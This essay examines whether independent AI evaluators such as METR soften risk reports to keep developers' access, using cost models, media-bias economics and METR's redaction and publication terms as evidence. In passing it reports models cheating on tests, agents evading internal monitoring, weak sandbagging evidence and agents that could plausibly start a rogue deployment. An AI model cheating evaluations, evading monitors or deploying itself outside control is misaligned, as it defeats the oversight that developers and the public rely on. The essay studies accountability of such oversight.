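A second evaluator takes no fees and relies on two developers for nearly all its early access. Its donors support it mainly because it tests unreleased models, so it values one developer's access and visibility at $3 million a year, and it expects that regaining them would take two years. With the same 20% added chance of losing them, the expected cost of candour is $1.2 million. This evaluator would lose $4 million if it were caught softening a report, and it puts the cost to its mission at $500,000, five times the first evaluator's figure. Softening still has an expected cost of only $900,000, which leaves the evaluator $300,000 better off than candour would.

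Fairly small changes would reverse the second result. The evaluator no longer gains from softening its report if it thinks the added chance of losing access is below 15%, expects to regain access within 18 months, or values access at less than $2.25 million a year.

Larger changes can put more pressure on the paid evaluator than on the unpaid one. Suppose one developer now provides most of the paid evaluator's income, $3.8 million a year after costs, and would take two years to replace. The unpaid evaluator has found donors for its work on public models, so it values the developer's access at only $1 million a year and expects to replace it within a year. The table shows all four cases, with money in millions of dollars.

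| | Paid, twenty clients | Unpaid, two developers | Paid, one main client | Unpaid, with other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of loss (*p*) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Access and visibility (*V*) | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Fees (*F*) | 0.3 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Years of loss (*T*) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Expected cost of candour** | **0.1** | **1.2** | **1.6** | **0.2** |
| Chance of discovery (*q*) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
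| Loss if discovered (*R*) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Cost to mission (*M*) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Expected cost of softening** | **0.4** | **0.9** | **0.4** | **0.9** |
| Does softening pay? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In these examples, whether the evaluator takes fees matters less than how much it gets from one developer and how quickly it could replace what it gets. METR relies less on any one developer than the invented unpaid evaluator does, since it names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. But none of these developers can give METR access to another's unreleased models, and nobody has published an estimate of what METR would lose if one withdrew.

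### Why nobody has to make a threat

The added chance of loss, *p*, is the evaluator's own estimate. An evaluator that puts it at 20% has the same reason to soften its report whether the developer threatened it, dropped a hint or never thought of retaliating. A developer could therefore get a milder report because of an unfounded fear, and could honestly deny having pressured anyone.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges this kind of influence but mentions no threat. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. For example, it let companies withdraw without public disclosure, set a relatively high bar for objecting to their redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

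METR's account is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator can change its conduct to protect a relationship, because METR had nothing to gain by inventing it. It is weaker evidence that the report was milder than it should have been. METR left out some unflattering claims, but it said they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with nothing to lose might have left out the same claims.

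The concessions METR described were mostly small, as one would expect from the calculation. An evaluator can weigh each sentence of a report the same way, and small omissions carry the least risk. Leaving out a comparison between two companies probably does little harm to the mission, and readers are unlikely to notice. Reversing a main conclusion would be much more dangerous, so fear of losing access is more likely to affect tone and secondary findings than to make the main conclusion false.

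Financial journalists have good reason to hold similar beliefs about the companies they cover. Call, Emett and colleagues (2022) found in *Meet the Press* that these journalists often face negative consequences for articles that show a company in a bad light. A conference summary of the study, which drew on a survey of 462 journalists and 18 follow-up interviews, adds that they rely heavily on private communication with managers, who often react badly to unfavourable articles. A journalist who has seen this happen to a colleague can expect the same treatment without being warned.

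### The bargain between journalists and their sources

In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (2002), the economists Dyck and Zingales wrote that managers often give journalists information in return for favourable coverage. They expected this to damage the media's credibility in the long run. They considered information that companies must disclose by law more reliable, partly because nobody has to give anything in exchange for it.

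Garcia-Pires, Kind and Sørgard (2012) modeled the exchange mathematically in *News Sources and Media Bias*. A source regularly offers a newspaper a scoop and asks it to leave out part of the story, with no contract binding either side. The newspaper knows the whole story and would sell more copies that day by printing all of it, but the source would then never give it another scoop.

Let *a* be the number of extra copies the newspaper would sell with the full story, and *c* the number it loses for each percentage point of the story it leaves out. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives next period's profit relative to this period's. The newspaper keeps to the bargain as long as it has to leave out no more than *d* × *a* / *c* percent of the story.

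If *a* is 10,000 copies, *c* is 200 and *d* is 0.9 (all invented figures), the newspaper will leave out up to 45% of the story. At 45%, each trimmed scoop sells only 1,000 extra copies, but the newspaper values an endless series of such scoops as much as one day with 10,000 extra copies. If it cared less about the future, with *d* at 0.5, it would leave out no more than 25%.

The newspaper is therefore more compliant when it is more patient or the scoop is more valuable. The same may be true of evaluators. One that hopes to follow a developer's models for many years has more reason to keep the developer's goodwill than an academic with a single project. Garcia-Pires and colleagues also report that later empirical work by Dyck and Zingales found more favourable coverage when demand for the information was high and journalists had no alternative source. Both conditions hold for an unreleased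 frontier model.

Competition among newspapers can reduce the bias or make it worse, depending partly on whether a rival can get the story without the source's help. Dyck and Zingales thought competition would usually help, because a competitor is likely to publish bad news that a newspaper withholds. In the model by Garcia-Pires and colleagues, however, the source controls the story and can take it to a rival. A newspaper that offends the source then loses future scoops and loses readers to the rival that gets them, so it will agree to leave out more. The source may even do best with the smaller newspaper, which has more readers to gain and will accept less of the story. Competition can still help readers in some cases, because a source that would have told a single newspaper nothing may talk if it can get better terms.

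The effect of competition among AI evaluators probably depends on how developers share access. If a developer picks one evaluator for each launch, every candidate has a reason to be agreeable. If several evaluators test the same model, as happened with o3, one may contradict another's softened report, so the softening is more likely to be discovered. This check is weaker when each evaluator tests for a different danger.

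An evaluator's reputation also depends partly on how other evaluators behave. Dyck and Zingales argued that a newspaper market can settle into either of two stable states. In one, readers trust newspapers, and each newspaper avoids secret deals because it would lose that trust. In the other, most newspapers make such deals, and an honest one loses little by joining them because it has trouble convincing readers that it is different. If readers came to see all evaluators as the developers' partners, *R* would fall, and evaluators would more often gain by softening their reports.

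### Whether the developer would really withdraw

An evaluator has good reason to fear withdrawal only if the developer would gain by it. Withdrawing access cannot undo a report that is already public, so any gain has to come later. The developer might avoid further harsh reports, save its staff some time and make other evaluators more careful. Let *B* be the value of all this to the developer, and *C* the value of the evaluator's findings and good name, which the developer would lose. Let *s* be the chance that the public notices the withdrawal, and *D* the damage to the developer if it does. Withdrawal pays when

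*B* > *C* + *s* × *D*

Suppose *B* is $2 million, *C* is $1 million and *D* is $5 million. If the public has a 10% chance of noticing, withdrawal costs the developer $1.5 million, which is less than *B*, so the developer gains by withdrawing. If the chance is 50%, withdrawal costs $3.5 million and the developer loses by it. The cost equals *B* when the chance is 20%. An evaluator that knew these figures, and trusted the developer to act in its own interest, would have little to fear if the chance were above 20%.

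Outsiders may not notice when a developer withdraws access. METR, for instance, can keep its access to a model confidential, so outsiders may not know it had access in the first place. A developer can also reduce access gradually, by shortening the testing window or answering questions more slowly. This hurts the evaluator less than a complete break, but it is also less risky for the developer because it looks like ordinary scheduling.

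The developer's decision also depends on what it expects from the next report. In the newspaper model, the source stops talking after one breach because it no longer trusts the newspaper to hold anything back and would rather have no story than the full one. A developer that considers an evaluator permanently hostile has much the same reason to withdraw access. A developer has less reason to withdraw if it thinks the evaluator was harsh because that model was dangerous, since a safer model should get a better report.

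### Choosing evaluators who are already mild

A developer can get mild reports even if no evaluator ever softens one. Suppose ten evaluators would honestly disagree about a model, with six calling the risk low and four calling it high, because they use different tests or start from different assumptions. A developer that has read their earlier work can invite three of the six. All three will then report that the risk is low, although four of the ten evaluators would have called it high.

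The developer can't just invite the mildest evaluator it can find, because readers have to believe the report. In an unfinished draft, *Information Gatekeeping, Access Control and Media Bias*, Eraslan and Özertürk (2016) model a similar problem, in which a politician decides whether to give a journalist access before an election. The journalist may be honest, may always hide bad news, or may do whatever serves her career. The politician grants access only if voters trust her enough for a good report to change their votes and he privately thinks she is likely enough to hide bad news.

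A careerist can keep up her reputation with both the politician and the voters. When she hides bad news, the politician knows exactly what she did, but the voters have only a rough indication of the truth and may keep trusting her. Eraslan and Özertürk found that this is possible only if, among other conditions, the public can learn little from other sources.

AI developers have a similar advantage before a launch, because they know far more about the model than the report's readers do and can recognise softening that readers would miss. The advantage shrinks once other people can use the model. An evaluator that is sincerely hard to alarm is just as useful to a developer that wants a mild report from a trusted source, though it would also be unfair to call that evaluator corrupt.

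Protecting evaluators from retaliation reduces their fear of losing access, but it doesn't stop developers from selecting evaluators that are already mild and would write the same reports with guaranteed access. Researchers could look for such selection by comparing invited and uninvited evaluators on models that both can test after release. If the invited ones were consistently milder, selection would be a likely explanation, though long contact with developers might also have changed their views. Developers do invite some evaluators that criticise them, including METR, so they evidently do not select for mildness alone. But outsiders rarely learn which evaluators a developer chose not to invite.

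### What the calculation leaves out

People may write kindly about those they know without being afraid of anything. Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, studied 651 corporate takeovers that both the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times covered between 1997 and 2016. Journalists who had a working relationship with the buyer, which Xu inferred from repeated coverage of the company over the previous year, used about 37% fewer negative words than journalists who did not. Because Xu compared two articles on the same takeover, it is unlikely that the friendlier journalists had better deals to write about. Xu estimated that journalists' ties to a company influenced coverage about as much as spending $200,000 a month on advertising in a national newspaper.

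This is strong evidence that relationships can affect coverage about as much as substantial sums of money. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from journalists' need for information. Xu also suggests that journalists and managers who know each other may share an outlook or be friends. Journalists who had attended the same university as the chief executive used about 20% fewer negative words, though a shared university does not by itself make a journalist depend on the executive for stories. These cases were too rare to prove much, but they suggest that guaranteed access would not remove all the bias.

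The calculation also treats an evaluator as one person with one set of interests, which leaves out staff who hope to work for a developer. In Xu's data, connected journalists were 17% more likely than others to later work for firms in the industry they had ties to.

Evaluators may also hold back a true finding because they fear being wrong. *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2018) models a news outlet that wants to be known for high quality and faces no pressure from sources. Without competitors, the outlet suppresses scoops even when the evidence is strong. Competition leads it to publish well-supported scoops, but it still holds back weaker evidence that would have been informative. An evaluator that leaves out an alarming but uncertain result may have the same motive, and readers would find it hard to tell this from deference to the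 developer.

Finally, the calculation leaves out any extra donations that an alarming report brings in. In the first version of the unpaid evaluator's case, softening the report was worth $300,000 more than candour, so an extra $400,000 in donations after a harsh report would make candour the better choice. Much larger donations could tempt the evaluator to exaggerate.

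## How a report can be softened, from contract to final wording

METR described in unusual detail how it made its *Frontier Risk Report*, including where it gave way to the companies it was assessing. The pilot's assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wrote a private report for each of the four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, published in May.

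Like most assessments, the pilot began with an agreed scope and a confidentiality contract, then moved through testing, a private draft, company review, redactions, final wording and publication. A developer can soften a report at any of these stages, and readers will notice the changes made at only some of them.

### Scope and confidentiality

A report can be softened before any testing begins, when the developer and the evaluator agree on what will be assessed. A developer worried about one of its practices can offer something else to assess instead. Readers then get an accurate report on a narrow subject and can't tell whether the evaluator asked to cover more.

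METR usually tells readers how narrow its reviews were. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight, so a careful reader would not mistake it for an investigation of the company.

What a developer leaves out of its own report is harder to notice than a redaction, which at least shows that something is missing. When METR reviewed redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it could see each redacted passage and judge the reason for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered an Anthropic report that had no specific redactions to judge. Anthropic had relied on non-public evidence in writing that report, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave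 the evidence out.

The confidentiality agreement determines what an evaluator can later publish. In November 2025 OpenAI published parts of its agreements with outside testers. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they must submit each text to OpenAI and wait for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clauses don't limit the review to those grounds, so an evaluator would have trouble showing that OpenAI had broken the agreement by rejecting a report for another reason.

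Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Each version or snapshot of a model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the planned publication date. For example, if an evaluator tests a checkpoint in July and OpenAI launches a later version in August, the evaluator still needs permission to publish what it learned from the July checkpoint in September, because OpenAI never released that checkpoint. The same is true of a version without safeguards, which may be the only one that shows what the model can do.

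One of the published clauses lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will usually be obsolete. OpenAI calls the clauses illustrative, so some evaluators may have negotiated better ones. Under the published terms, though, an evaluator would normally need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

METR's confidentiality policy keeps even more from the public. Only the researchers directly involved may know which developer has shared an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may not draw on non-public information when commenting on a developer. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model counts as a slip, because listeners could work out by elimination which models it does have. Developers would probably not share their models without such precautions. But if a developer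 cancelled an evaluation halfway through, few people at METR would know whose model it was, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

### Testing and the private draft

During testing, a developer can refuse a request for data or answer it slowly. Reports usually list what the evaluator received, but not what it requested and didn't get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The access still exceeded METR's expectations and included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with Anthropic's researchers. METR neither requested nor received use of the unreleased models.

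The evaluator may then show the developer a private draft, which can include details that the evaluator could never publish. The developer can correct mistakes in the draft, but it also learns what the public report is likely to contain while there is still time to influence it.

In the pilot, METR gave each participating company a silent exit, a right to withdraw for any reason without the public being told, until the company approved the disclosure of any of its non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before it obtained that approval, so a company that disliked METR's findings about itself could have withdrawn after reading them.

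Suppose six companies join an exercise like this, the private reports describe serious weaknesses at two of them, and both leave. The public report then covers only the four companies with better practices. Everything in it may be true, but readers will get too favourable an impression of the industry. METR's report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether any others started the process and dropped out.

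The option can affect a report even if nobody uses it. Until a company approves its first disclosure, an evaluator that argues too hard over one paragraph risks losing everything the company has provided. It could still write about that company's public models, but without the information that made the exercise worthwhile.

METR explained the silent exit by its need for strong working relationships with companies. There is a reasonable case for it, because a company that volunteers and then withdraws in public will look worse than one that never volunteered, so cautious companies might refuse to join without a quiet way out. This case is strongest for a pilot, when nobody knows what the process will be like, and weakens once several companies have been through it.

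### Company review and redaction

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Several interesting details that supported the report's main claims were removed without a note to readers.

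The report includes a general statement that, except where METR says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This is useful to know, but a detail can matter to readers without being necessary to a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator writes that agents sometimes evaded a company's monitoring. Describing one such evasion, including how long the staff took to notice, would not change that conclusion, but it might persuade many more readers to take it seriously.

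METR also admitted that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, again citing its working relationships. It presumably accepted some redactions that it would have challenged if it had cared less about the companies' goodwill, but readers can't tell how many.

One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft of the public report as notice, without asking for approval. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. Sharing a draft helps catch errors, and a company has a fair claim to see what an evaluator is about to publish about it. Sharing it a week early also gives the company time to prepare a public reply or argue for gentler phrasing. Readers see only the final text, so they have to take METR's word that the edits were minor.

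A general statement about redactions may tell readers little. METR assured readers of its earlier report on GPT-5 that the redactions did not affect its conclusions. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in reply to a reader on an online forum. METR had removed details and exact language from its "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on August 1, 2025.

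OpenAI could have a good commercial reason to withhold long extracts of reasoning, since competitors might learn from them how it trains its models. The case for withholding the exact wording of assurances is less obvious. An assurance may mention a trade secret, but readers need that wording to judge how much the company has committed to.

### What METR chose to leave out

METR made some of the omissions without the companies asking. In its main text, it thanked them for allowing "more editorial independence" than in earlier outside evaluations. Its admissions about the silent exit, the redactions and its own restraint are in a footnote to that sentence.

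METR says it could not firmly defend the unflattering claims it left out, and that they mattered little to its main findings. If this description is exact, METR kept unflattering claims that were relevant but hard to prove, as well as those that were well supported but marginal.

However, METR did not say whether it applied the same test to flattering claims. Suppose a draft contains ten weak and marginal claims that favour a company and ten that do not. An evaluator could cut six of the unfavourable ones, keep all the favourable ones and defend each cut, but the remaining weak claims would favour the company by ten to four. Readers could not tell whether this had happened without seeing the draft.

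METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The only reason it gave was the importance of its working relationships. It may have had another good reason, since companies that supply different information and redact different parts of it are hard to rank fairly. But a comparison would put pressure on the company with the weakest safeguards, and customers and officials would probably want one. If METR had not admitted to avoiding comparisons, many readers would have assumed that it lacked the data.

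METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions. It considered the pilot an excellent step forward but not a design for robust accountability, and it wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. A commenter on its summary thought the footnote might be the most important part of the report, because METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That may well be right, but METR still published a warning about all four companies' internal agents that none of them is likely to have welcomed.

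### Wording and timing

Gentler wording is hard to detect because a mild sentence can be accurate. For example, in its public report on itself in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold.

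METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was of it. Outsiders learned of the difference only because METR had seen both versions and could write about it.

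An evaluator that softens its own wording leaves even less evidence of the change. Outsiders cannot compare the published sentence with the blunter one the evaluator considered, and the developer that read the private draft has no reason to publish it.

Timing can also weaken a report. A developer whose written approval is necessary can delay publication by replying slowly, and readers will see only the publication date. In the pilot, the companies had no such power over the public text, but METR needed their decisions on what it could disclose to finish the report. About two months passed between the end of the assessment window and publication. METR did not blame the companies for the gap, and four private reports take time to write and discuss. Still, METR expected that within months AI agents could make a rogue deployment much harder to shut down, so even a short delay made its findings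 less current.

### Four sets of publication terms

OpenAI had more formal control over METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol than the four companies had over the pilot report, because it had a contractual right to approve or block the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidential information and intellectual property, and that OpenAI would not approve conclusions about risk. METR said it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

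METR could publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on anything else. METR's fairly reassuring verdict relied partly on benchmark scores and incidents that OpenAI had shared, and an alarming verdict would probably have relied on similar evidence. OpenAI could therefore have approved the reassuring post and blocked an alarming one, with only an informal understanding to prevent it. There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to do this, but METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

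The table compares these terms with those of the pilot and of two later pieces of work on Anthropic.

| METR's publication | Could a developer block it? | What could a developer redact? | What changed, according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently before approving any disclosure | Any non-public information about itself | Companies removed some supporting details; METR made minor edits |
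| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI could withhold approval of non-public information and of conclusions based on it | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 20, 2026 | Yes, Anthropic had a veto | Any part of the review | No redactions and no changed conclusions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
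| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 5, 2026 | No, Anthropic had only a redaction right | Any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The heaviest redactions came in November, when Anthropic had no veto. This is probably because METR had seen much more. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's risk report to work from, while the November team had training metrics and interviews that a competitor would want to read. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's control, since a report with none may come from an evaluator that saw very little.

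A veto can also affect a report without the developer using it, because an evaluator that knows its client can block publication may write a draft it expects to pass. METR's statement that it changed no conclusions during review is good evidence about what happened after the developer received the draft, but it can't show what METR might have written if the developer had no veto. A redaction right creates less of this pressure, because the developer can remove a figure but can't stop the public from learning the conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's future work with Anthropic to have different terms, as Anthropic had announced new arrangements five days before their review appeared.

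### The redactions of November 2026

METR wrote at the top of its November assessment that it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It went further and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. Anthropic had the same right to redact that review, which also described every redaction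 that had mattered to its conclusions.

This gives readers much more information about the missing details than the pilot report did. They can see which of METR's arguments rest on hidden evidence and discount those arguments if they wish, but they still cannot check them.

Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa, the main public support for this is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the rate of improvement had risen about 1.9 times. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. A sceptic who considers only the published figures could therefore reasonably believe that the speed-up was slight. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, so METR could not publish it in response. METR acknowledged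 that readers had to trust its judgement more than it would have liked.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. He took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make in public. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

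If Mowshowitz is right about the stronger case, the redactions made METR's warning less persuasive than its evidence warranted, even though METR did not change its conclusions. They would then have softened the report, whatever Anthropic intended. However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it, so not all of it was necessarily alarming.

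Missing evidence is a bigger problem in an AI evaluation than in a financial audit. Investors accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices because auditors follow common methods and other people know roughly what they checked. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no such settled methods. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. On this view, other researchers need evidence they can argue about, even when they trust the evaluator.

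### Telling secrecy from softening

Developers have some secrets that they ought to keep. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information in private and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR accepts much of this. It finds it valuable when developers share technical details in confidence, and thinks it very reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks.

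One useful test of a trade-secret redaction is whether the developer would remove the same information if it were flattering. A faster training method is valuable to a competitor whether or not it embarrasses the developer. An employee's complaint that managers ignored a warning would teach a competitor nothing about building models, so a developer that redacted it but left in an employee's praise for the same managers would be protecting its reputation.

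Anthropic's November redactions are hard to judge by this test, because information about how AI speeds up research matters to the public for much the same reason that it matters to competitors. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is serious even for people who care only about safety, since a faster race could leave every developer with less time for precautions. It also serves Anthropic's interests, and outsiders cannot test it without seeing the details.

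An evaluator that has seen the redacted material can give an independent opinion on whether the redactions were necessary, as METR did for the Opus 4.6 report. But in November, according to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's explanation for redacting METR's own evidence without endorsing it. Readers therefore know the redactions were extensive and what Anthropic said they were for, but have no independent opinion on whether each was necessary.

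METR's right to disclose redactions may also give developers more reason to withhold evidence from the evaluator in the first place, since they can expect readers to hear about every important redaction. A developer can propose a narrower scope or refuse a request for data, and the public will not learn of either unless the evaluator reports it. The same is true of a silent exit and of claims that the evaluator drops before writing a draft. METR could make refusals visible by publishing a list of the data it requested but did not receive, as it already does for important evidence it saw but could not discuss.

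## Unwelcome findings by unpaid evaluators and the access that followed

Since April 2025, METR has published quite a lot that developers would dislike, which suggests that it does not always put its access first. That month, it complained about the short time it had to test OpenAI's o3. It also found that o3 had a "high propensity" to cheat on tests, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

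The table lists METR's main findings about OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the access it received next. Most of the dates come from the list of updates on METR's website, but the dates of the three 2025 OpenAI evaluations come from its separate list of evaluation reports. "Next" describes only the order of events, since some of the access was already under way when METR published the finding.

| Date | Subject | Bottom line | Main criticism | Access given next |
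|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | METR expected higher scores with more effort | o3 often cheated; testing time was short | GPT-5: three weeks, the model's reasoning and a checklist of assurances |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Similar models unlikely to pose the main risks METR studied | Many cases of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two weeks before launch |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk low | Anthropic may be overconfident that it would notice hidden reasoning | Unredacted report on Opus 4.6; three weeks testing internal monitoring |
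| November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Low-risk improvement, in line with the trend | None major; METR called its own evidence on sandbagging weak | OpenAI's most capable internal model, for the pilot |
| March 12, 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Risk very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak | Non-public material for the May review |
| March 26, 2026 | Anthropic's internal monitoring | Several new vulnerabilities | One researcher could defeat monitors with modest effort | Non-public material for the May review |
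| May 8, 2026 | Anthropic's report on automated research | Risk very low, but the report does not show it | Poor survey evidence and a gap in the argument | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff; Opus 5.5 before release |
| May 2026 | Internal agents at four developers | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Such deployments may soon be much harder to stop | From OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol before release |
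| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Not significantly beyond the state of the art | Highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model | Three weeks testing internal monitoring |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal monitoring | Several new vulnerabilities | Same as the bottom line | A place among OpenAI's embedded evaluators |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's second report on automated research | Risk from its July models low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Not yet known; employee-like access had begun in October |

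### The review of May 2026

The May review is the hardest to explain as the work of a timid evaluator. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR answered that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with it.

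Part of the dispute concerned a survey about the use of the model inside Anthropic. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can noticeably change the results of a small survey.

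METR's other main objection was more fundamental. Anthropic had considered whether a model could automate research entirely, but a model might substantially speed up AI research long before it could do all of it, which could also be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Since the launch, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

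METR also made it hard for anyone to soften this review unnoticed. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision, with an appendix on the differences, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. In the second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR kept its unfavorable conclusion.

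METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report is harder to interpret, because METR published only the final version. An earlier draft raised 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published review raised 9 minor and 3 significant. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its objections and that some issues in the final version were new. In one documented change, Anthropic added details about how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1 at METR's suggestion. An evaluator does its job well when it gets a developer to fix problems, but the totals could have fallen in the same way if METR had dropped objections to avoid conflict with Anthropic, and readers would have had no draft to compare.

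### The threshold verdict of November 2026

Three months after the May review, Anthropic let METR study almost exactly the question that METR had accused it of neglecting. Anthropic later heavily redacted this assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

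Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the acceleration of AI research, as an early warning of greater danger. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, whose METR colleagues carried out the assessment, went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

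METR probably had more to lose than ever from offending Anthropic when it published its verdict. Three weeks earlier, on October 15, Anthropic had announced that it was starting to give a METR team employee-like access. The evidence also seems to have made METR more worried than it had expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's central estimate was a speed-up of about two times.

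It is less clear how unwelcome the verdict was. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding of rapid acceleration therefore supported what Anthropic was already telling the public. METR's finding about the threshold was more awkward, because it suggested the company had been slow to recognise a warning sign it had defined itself.

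The May review offered Anthropic no such benefit. It found fault with the company's reasoning and arithmetic, and a company that asks people to trust its safety work has little to gain from public criticism of that kind. The review is better evidence than the November verdict that METR will risk giving offence, even though the November verdict was more alarming.

### Why later access does not settle the matter

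OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR more access after it criticized them. OpenAI made METR one of its embedded evaluators a few weeks after METR reported new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. Anthropic at first showed reports to METR, then gave it internal data and interviews, and finally employee-like access.

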